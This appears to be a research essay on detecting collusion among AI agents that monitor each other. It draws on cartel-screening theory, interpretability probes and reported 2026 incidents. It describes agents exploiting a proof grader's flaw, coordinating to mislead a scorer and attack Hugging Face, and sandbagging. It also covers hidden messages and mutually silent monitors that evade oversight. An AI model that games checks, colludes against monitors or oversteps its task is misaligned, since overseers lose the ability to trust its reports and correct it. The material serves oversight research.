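Competition authorities have a similar problem with cartels, whose bids may look like ordinary competition. Many run statistical screens on bids and investigate firms with suspicious patterns. In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when cartels adapt to the screen.

A plausible screen for collusion can backfire. In one model, firms bid repeatedly for contracts and the lowest bid wins. An authority investigates every firm if the winning price jumps up or down, since a jump may mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed. Take two firms with no costs and a maximum price of 1. If both always bid 1, each earns 0.5 per round on average. A firm that slightly undercuts the other earns almost 1 at once, but nothing afterwards. Without the authority, collusion therefore requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.5. With the authority,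 undercutting also makes the price fall, which triggers an investigation of both firms. If the penalty is large enough, it deters undercutting, so even impatient firms will keep the price at 1.

An overseer of AI agents would make the same mistake by investigating everyone whenever fault reports suddenly rise. In a group that had not been reporting faults, the first agent to report honestly would trigger an investigation that included itself.

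Ortner and colleagues call a test asymptotically safe if a competitive firm passes it with probability at least 1 − G(M), where M is the number of rounds examined and G(M) shrinks to zero as M grows. A competitive firm is one that makes its most profitable bid in each round, given how the others behave. This bound must hold under all the market conditions the authority considers possible, even if every other firm is colluding.

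This last requirement keeps the test from strengthening a cartel. A firm that leaves the cartel and bids competitively while the authority is watching will almost certainly pass, so the cartel can't threaten it with the authority's penalty. Ortner and colleagues prove that, with enough data, safe tests add essentially no new ways to collude and cost competitive firms almost nothing.

A comparable test for AI monitors could use faults the overseer knows about, either because they were planted as tests or because a trusted person found them later. Suppose honest monitors miss 20% of such faults, and a monitor fails the test if it misses more than 40%. An honest monitor then fails 3.3% of the time with ten known faults and 0.03% of the time with 50, whatever the other monitors do. A test that fails any monitor whose report rate is far from the group's average could fail an honest monitor, because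 one honest monitor among ten silent ones would stand out. The 40% limit would also often fail honest monitors if the faults were so hard that they missed half of them.

Passing a safe test does not prove honesty. Ortner and colleagues show that surviving cartels adapt so that they nearly always pass. The test can still reduce collusion, because adapting lowers the cartel's profit. In one of their examples, colluding firms profit most when both bid the maximum price, so the authority looks for an excess of near-ties, which competitive firms rarely produce when preparing a bid costs money. To pass, the colluding firms must sometimes bid lower, and for some values of δ the lost profit makes collusion collapse.

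In about 400 public auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, close bids were very rare. The cartel may have adapted to screens for near-ties, or a mediator may have helped it coordinate its bids. This pattern is suspicious because a competitive firm whose rivals never came close would raise its price, since it could do so without losing the contract. The authority can therefore use the missing close bids as a second safe test.

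### Screening the monitoring records

When the overseer has few known faults, it can still compare the monitors with each other. Under a fair lottery, each monitor sees a random sample of each worker's output, so monitors that check B's work should report faults in it about equally often, apart from differences in skill. If A reports faults in B's work far less often than the other monitors do, but reports other workers' faults at the usual rate, the overseer has reason to look at that pair.

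A lack of fault reports from one monitor is weaker evidence of collusion when the overseer is watching many pairs of agents. Suppose honest monitors report a fault in 10% of B's work, and A has checked 50 pieces of it. The overseer would expect five reports, and the probability of none is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But eleven agents form 110 combinations of monitor and worker, so even if every agent is honest, there is a 43% chance that at least one combination will show no reports after 50 checks.

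The table shows how many checks of each combination the overseer needs before it can treat complete silence as suspicious, if it accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm across the whole group.

| Share of work in which honest monitors report a fault | Chance of no reports in 50 honest checks | Checks needed per combination | Total checks for eleven agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 89 | 9,790 |
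| 1% | 61% | 926 | 101,860 |
| 0.1% | 95% | about 9,300 | about 1,023,000 |

The method is practical when faults are common but nearly useless when they are rare. Checking both directions together helps, because if A and B are exchanging favours, neither should report the other. At a report rate of 10%, this reduces the number of checks needed from 89 to 41 in each direction. Combining all of a monitor's checks helps only if the monitor is lenient towards everyone. If A spares just one of its ten colleagues, its overall report rate falls only from 10% to 9%.

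The calculation assumes that colluding agents never report each other, so it would miss a pair that reports small faults and passes serious ones. Comparing the severity of reported faults could help detect such a pair. Two copies of a model may also report few faults because they make the same errors, so the overseer should compare them with other pairs of the same model before concluding that they are trading favours.

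If all eleven agents report nothing, every combination has zero reports and none stands out. A trusted person then has to re-examine some of the approved work, which takes little effort. If 10% of approved pieces contain a fault, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty piece. If 1% do, the sample has to be 299 for the same chance. Finding out that a group is letting faults through takes far less work than finding out which two agents are covering for each other.

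### How a screen can go wrong

In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) ran a screen for collusion on records from a small public wiki that thousands of AI agents had used as a message board. He listed pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours and counted how many pairs came from two different agents. He then shuffled the agents' names at random many times to estimate the count expected by chance.

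His first analysis found coordination with a p-value of 0.0005, meaning chance would produce a result this extreme about once in 2,000 attempts. But he had included only pairs by different agents in the list. All 2,286,667 pairs therefore counted as coordination before the shuffling began, and the test would have given a significant result on any data. He noticed the mistake only because the number of pairs equaled the number of "coordinated" pairs.

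In the corrected test, 88.6% of 27,162 pairs came from different agents, significantly less than expected by chance. Agents were mostly making several edits in a row to their own pages. Yet the agents had coordinated, since about 32% of all edits contained messages they were relaying to each other. With 606 agents in the comparison, the test had little power to detect moderate coordination.

An overseer could make the same error with monitoring records by selecting pairs that look too friendly and then testing whether they are unusually friendly. Busy parts of a project can also distort the result. Adding eight heavily used pages to Murtuza's data increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Keyword searches were no more reliable. A search for general words such as "message" and "reply" found 33 edits, while a search for words the agents actually used, such as "relay" and "cohort",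 found 4,320.

### Talking about collusion and acting on it

Even an accurate reading of the messages may not reveal what the agents did. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured messages and actions separately in *COLOSSEUM*. They gave teams of language models shared tasks, such as dividing up software jobs or scheduling hospital patients, and used a scoring rule to calculate what each agent could have achieved by acting differently.

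The difference between an agent's best possible score and its actual score, with everyone else's actions held fixed, is its regret. To measure whether a coalition gained from its actions, Nakamura and colleagues calculated

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition.

A positive number means that the coalition's members came closer to their own best outcomes than the others did. A separate language model read the conversations and rated the signs of collusion from 0 to 5. In a check on 36 transcripts, its ratings matched the human consensus about as well as an individual person's did.

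The researchers then gave two agents a private channel without asking them to collude. Across 19 models, the conversation score rose by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the private channel had no reliable effect on what the agents did. Advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, which is about what chance would produce.

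One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did gain from the channel when the researchers tested it on 50 random versions of the task instead of ten. They had chosen it for this larger test because its first result was large, and they treat the finding as exploratory. When they instructed the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the advantage increased for 15 of the 19 models.

For mutual monitoring, the equivalent of coalition advantage is whether faults go unreported. The transcript can mislead an overseer about this, because two agents may discuss going easy on each other and still report every fault, or report none without ever discussing it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* also cites studies showing that models can pass hidden messages in ordinary text, so a transcript with no sign of collusion does not prove that the agents acted independently.

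Coalition advantage has its own limits as a detector. The researchers chose which two agents formed the coalition, while an overseer usually has to find out which agents are colluding. They could also calculate the best possible outcome, which nobody can do for most real work.

### Reading the agents' internal activity

A language model computes lists of numbers called activations as it writes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise patterns in them. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones, then combined the probe scores for all the agents in a group.

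Their training data came from committees of four agents that voted on questions in medicine, finance and other fields. In some runs, the researchers secretly told some of the agents to steer the vote. One way to combine the scores is to take the highest, which works if a single agent stands out. Another assumes two colluders and compares the top two scores with the bottom two:

S = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2.

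If the scores are 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 0, S is 2.5. Rose and colleagues argue that no single rule is likely to be best when the coalition's size and the signal's strength are unknown, and none was best in all their tests.

The results here are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The hardest test for anyone reading the conversation was a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and secretly told a partner when to bet more. The best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open models, although the probes were trained only on committees. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when told to look for suspicious behaviour in the same conversations, flagged every game, including the honest ones.

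The near-perfect figures are for whichever method worked best on each model, but an overseer would have to choose one beforehand. The blackjack test also had only 40 runs, so it included too few honest games to tell whether a detector would raise a false alarm once in a hundred games or once in a thousand. The probes worked less reliably on other kinds of task.

### Three pitfalls

In the committee runs, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had been instructed to collude. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tests whether probes do this, using 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. In the committee discussions, groups of three to eight agents talk for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and a target that the colluders secretly favour.

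The benchmark's most useful feature is a set of groups that resemble colluders but are not:

| Group | How it resembles collusion | Why it is not collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Refusers | They receive the colluders' instruction and invitation | A note says they have declined, and they refuse in private |
| Honest coordinators | They have an extra instruction and a private channel | Their motive is honest |
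| Agents with an open preference | They favour the target | They may say so openly |
| Groups under cost pressure | Something pushes them towards the target | The pressure comes from a public announcement |

The probe built with Rose and colleagues' method distinguished colluders from refusers no better than guessing (AUROC 0.46). The researchers also rebuilt a second published type of detector, which flagged 88% of colluders but also 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators.

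A new probe, trained with the look-alike groups as honest examples, scored well, but mostly by detecting the instruction. When the researchers set the alarm so that 1% of honest discussions triggered it, the probe caught 86% of attempts at collusion before the vote. It also separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed. Removing the text also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the drop.

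Another pitfall is testing a detector after the vote, because successful collusion by definition produces votes for the target. A rule that flags any group with such a vote reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected no collusion before it.

A probe that outperforms a detector that reads the conversation may not be better at interpreting evidence, since the probe has access to information that the public conversation doesn't contain. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The best detector the researchers could build from public positions caught only 5% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate.

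The researchers tested whether the activations also reveal an agent's own decision by giving agents identical instructions and letting each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. The best version of the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more training examples did not improve it. Its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly, so it may respond partly to private agreement of any kind.

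If 20 of 10,000 group decisions involved collusion, this alarm would catch nine of them and flag about 100 honest decisions, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

### Collusion that nobody asked for

Monitors that trade favours or go easy on their peers usually have no instruction to do so. To get closer to this case, the researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and left it out of every prompt. On ten new scenarios, the probe that had responded mostly to instructions separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe can therefore detect a collusive goal that appears in no prompt, or at least some trace left by the training.

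Turning that score into an alarm was harder. At the threshold set on the earlier data, the probe flagged every colluding group but also 21% of the groups with honestly trained agents. The probe trained on agents' choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

Results for collusion that agents develop by themselves depend on the setting. Rose and colleagues found that their probes partly carried over to such cases. In one environment, only 2 of 229 collusive episodes mentioned the coordination in the conversation, so reading messages would have been almost useless. In another set of episodes, where the agents discussed their collusion openly, a simple word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89, while the probe from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* was at chance.

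Probes also require access to the model's activations, which customers using a closed model through its developer's service do not have. Developers can use probes on their own models, and so can anyone who runs an open model.

Even an unreliable detector can be useful if the overseer does not punish agents based on its output alone. Ortner and colleagues point out that a rule remains safe if it penalises only those who fail both a safe test and a second test, however poor the second test is. An overseer could use a probe's alarm or an odd pattern of reports to decide whose approvals a trusted person should re-examine first. It would then penalise a monitor only if that monitor also failed the test based on known faults, which an honest monitor almost always passes.

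## Observed cases: groups of AI agents at work

In several incidents in 2026, large groups of AI agents broke the rules of their tasks in view of other agents. These incidents show how agents responded to another agent's misconduct when no experimenter had set out to provoke it. They did not test mutual monitoring, because nobody had assigned the agents to check each other.

### One hundred agents and a shared library

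Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Six of its researchers describe the run in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), which Clark summarises in *Import AI 472*. The researchers had meant to study how the agents would collaborate.

The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step. An automated grader accepted or rejected each submission. The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. Their instructions required genuine proofs and warned that submissions trying to bypass the check would get no credit.

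In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 of the problems properly. One of them then found a flaw in the grader that made it accept false proofs. The system put these proofs in the library, where agents looking for good techniques found them and copied the trick. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems. That was about one every 48 seconds, compared with one every 92 seconds before, although the remaining problems were presumably harder.

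The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the ban and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working on genuine proofs and never noticed |

The agents that switched to cheating had seen false proofs pass without penalty, and one of them concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff. The rules also put honest agents at a disadvantage, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. An honest agent could lose a problem it was still working on to a cheater that had spent almost no effort. None of this depended on favours between particular agents, so changing their partners would probably not have helped.

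The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. The shares in the table describe only one run.

### Complaints that nobody read

Nobody had asked the whistleblowers to check anything. One agent, prover-beta, went through the library, worked out what had happened and told three colleagues that they had been "swindled". It also asked the organisers to disqualify the cheats, and noted in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until they restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and left the run. Prover-phi guessed that the organisers were testing the agents' honesty, and demanded that they take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several whistleblowers and some of the cheats suggested repairs to the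 grader.

These efforts failed to stop the cheating. The agents sent complaints to an address they thought would reach the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over. The agents also could not dispute an accepted proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it.

Much of what honest monitoring needs was already in place. A false proof stays in the library, where anyone can re-examine it, and this is the kind of evidence that works best in Strulovici's theory. Some agents were willing to look for faults and report them without reward. In the whistleblowing experiment with people, almost nobody used a reporting channel that led to no sanctions. DeepMind's agents used theirs, but they did not know that nobody was reading it.

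A rough calculation suggests that compulsory checks might have stopped between 24% and 87% of false proofs. It supposes that every proof needed the approval of one other agent, drawn by lot from the remaining 99, before the system accepted it. The lower figure assumes that only the 24 whistleblowers would have recognised and reported a false proof, and the higher figure assumes that all 86 agents that never cheated would have done so. With three monitors and a rule that one report is enough to reject a proof, the range is 57% to 99.8%. The ranges are wide because nobody knows what the 62 unaware agents would have done if asked to check a false proof.

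The researchers argue that DeepMind needed to do more than repair the grader, because agents that search quickly and persistently will look for the next flaw. Each repair gives the operator a temporary advantage at best. The researchers draw on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources. In her terms, the library is a commons, and its users need a say in the rules, a way to settle disputes, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence.

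They also argue that the shared record made peer checking possible. The library and the messages spread the cheating, but they also let honest agents discover it and warn each other. Cutting off communication would have stopped this informal checking without fixing the flaw.

That is a good reason to keep a record that monitors can read, but a weaker reason to show every accepted proof to all the workers at once. Without the library, each agent would have had to find the flaw itself or hear about it in a message, so the cheating would probably have spread more slowly. An operator could have monitors check new proofs before releasing them to the other workers. It is also better to keep complaints confidential, because a public warning that describes a flaw can teach others to use it, and naming the accuser makes retaliation easier.

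### Agents that found each other

DeepMind had given its agents a place to talk. In two other incidents, OpenAI agents improvised one.

The smaller incident took place on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) analysed 14,591 archived edits from May to early July 2026, made under 3,103 user names. The agents were answering research questions in a timed evaluation. They asked each other for answers and pooled their results, and within a day they settled on common formats for their messages.

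It is not clear that coordinating helped the agents much. Among the 510 groups whose progress Lütje could follow, those that coordinated more did not reliably get further. He could not see whether their answers were right, so the result does not show whether coordination affected accuracy.

It is also unclear how the common formats spread. Among newcomers that began without a marker used on other agents' pages, 40.2% of those that later adopted it had first requested a page that carried it, compared with 31.7% of those that never adopted it. Lütje first took the difference as a sign that agents were learning from each other, then withdrew that interpretation. Similar agents may behave alike, and the pages they chose to visit may also explain the difference.

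In the larger incident, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 met on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

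Many of the agents on the board could not complete their tasks in the intended way, and they looked together for another way to pass. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited an interest in how the test was scored as a reason for joining, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. AI agents classified these reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

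Some agents helped their peers to their own disadvantage. One agent that was running out of budget passed its notes to a successor with the same task. Others took part in experiments that could ruin their chances of passing, sometimes after a recruiter pressured them. One of them described its help as altruistic because it would no longer be running when the others benefited.

Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades of help and noticed no free-riding. An OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which could explain much of this behaviour. If the agents helped out of trained habit, they did not need a favour in return, so rotation would do little to prevent such help.

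The agents also followed their peers' example. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, partly because of "peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in.

This does not prove that the group corrupted its members. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it may therefore have been unusually ready to follow the others.

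Occasionally one agent held another back. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

These vetoes resemble the peer discipline that Levine and Modica describe, in which a group enforces whatever rule it has adopted. The agents on the board could restrain each other, but most of them accepted the attack itself. An operator relying on their vetoes would have learned only what the group disapproved of, which was much less than OpenAI had forbidden.

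### Coordination without a monitor

The OpenAI incidents are strong evidence that agents can coordinate without permission, but much weaker evidence that a monitor would cover for a worker.

The agents on the wiki were breaking the rules of their evaluation, but Lütje could not identify a defined payoff or any way for them to learn whether their answers were correct. Researchers usually define collusion as an advantage that some gain at the expense of others. The agents coordinated, but it is uncertain whether they gained such an advantage.

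The agents on the message board had a clearer purpose. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they worked together on ways to mislead it. They were wrong about the scorer, but they did collude in the sense that they intended to defeat a check.

But none of the agents had the job of checking another agent's work. Anderson adds that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems for these evaluations. The incident therefore cannot show whether an agent with a duty to report would have stayed silent.

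The closest evidence is that no agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it. Others took their concerns to the message board and treated it as an authority.

In DeepMind's swarm, by contrast, about a quarter of the agents objected. They had an address for complaints, and they had not come together through a search for ways to cheat. The models were also different, so the two cases cannot show which factor mattered most. An operator can still provide a reporting address without knowing this. Doing so takes little effort, but somebody has to read the reports.

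Anderson is more concerned about agents failing together. If one instance of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, other instances are likely to do the same. He concludes that monitors should always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families. The same problem appeared in the sampling calculation, where drawing more monitors from 20 identical copies offered no extra protection.

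### AI agents read the transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident depended on AI agents checking other AI agents. The three investigators had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the volume of text to 10,000 novels.

Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed other agents. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model, so the analysis agents were sometimes reading about copies of themselves.

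The investigators found several errors. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted malicious material to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers had approved the job.

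The second opinion was a weak cross-check because both analysis agents ran on the same model and the second was responding to the first one's account. Asking a different model to judge the transcript without seeing that account would have been a better test.

Wijk and colleagues saw no analysis agent clearly lying, but they are not confident that they would have detected it. Nothing in their account suggests that the agents traded favours. The analysis agents could expect nothing in return from the agents they were reading about, so leniency or shared error fits the known mistakes better. Rotating the work among more copies of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have fixed neither problem.

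The investigators checked some of their results against known facts. They searched their transcripts for the actions that had produced 100 random messages from the board, and found that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, which the investigators used to test their method for reconstructing timestamps.

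Judgements about an agent's reasons were harder to verify. The analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages, and the investigators often needed a lot of context to understand a single passage. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, apparently as tests. The investigators cannot rule out that they missed subtler changes. A monitor that reads a worker's log needs a log that the worker cannot alter, as in the witness system that Haeberlen and colleagues designed.

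### How much an AI auditor catches

METR's investigators had no complete set of correct answers to check their analysis agents against. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on METR transcripts that people had already reviewed and labelled. They used five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The two main kinds of misconduct in the transcripts were reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, where it hides how capable it is. With the alarm set to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The 80% figure may not apply to sandbagging that arises by itself, because researchers had typically produced the sandbagging in the transcripts by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instructions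 out of its reasoning.

As with the probes for collusion, most alarms are false when misconduct is rare. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, an auditor with these error rates flags 80 of them and 495 transcripts that contain none.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable where an overseer has to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An overseer who knows the error rates can make such an estimate with a standard correction:

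true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of the transcripts, and (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) gives the correct share of 1%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when misconduct is rare. If the actual false-alarm rate is 6% and the overseer still assumes 5%, the estimate rises to 2.3%, more than double the correct share. If 20% of the transcripts contained misconduct, the same error would raise the estimate only to 21%. An overseer therefore needs a good sample of misconduct-free transcripts from its own agents before it can trust a low estimate.

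Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have worked, but they kept the wording close to METR's original test to make the results comparable. The refusals may have nothing to do with peer-preservation, but a rota that includes such a model would still leave some work unchecked. The operator therefore needs a rule that passes a refused check to another monitor.

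Their results do not yet settle whether auditors favour models from their own company. Hall and Thompson have begun to study this separately. Such favouritism may matter more for mutual monitoring than the average catch rate does, because a team of agents often runs on one company's models.

### When outsiders review an AI developer

Outsiders who want to judge how well an AI developer oversees its own models depend on the access the developer gives them. In August 2026, Anthropic produced a risk report with a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anderson finds the report's assessments of present risk broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates the risk of failures shared by many agents. He also expects many of its arguments to weaken as models become more capable.

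*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a relatively lightweight assessment done for METR in October. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and did not test the company's models or monitoring. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they did not have the access to information described in that announcement. They expect different terms for future reviews.

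Jurkovic and colleagues also disclose that Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. They say Anthropic removed nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions.

The Hugging Face investigators worked under similar constraints. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outside researchers influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, an evaluator that depends on a company for its next invitation has some of the same incentives that auditors in Gujarat had before the reform, when plants chose who audited them.

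### No comparison of rotated and fixed monitors

None of these cases compares monitors that rotate with monitors that stay in place. In DeepMind's swarm, any agent could examine any accepted proof, but none was required to. OpenAI's agents had no monitoring duties, and the AI auditors in the other two studies never swapped roles with the agents whose transcripts they read. To make the comparison, an experimenter could plant false proofs among the submissions in DeepMind's set-up and run the same problems with fixed pairs, a fixed rotation and random pairs.

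The public cases are also biased toward behavior that is easy to notice. The agents involved left thousands of messages or accepted obviously false proofs. A monitor and a worker that quietly covered for each other would give nobody a reason to investigate.
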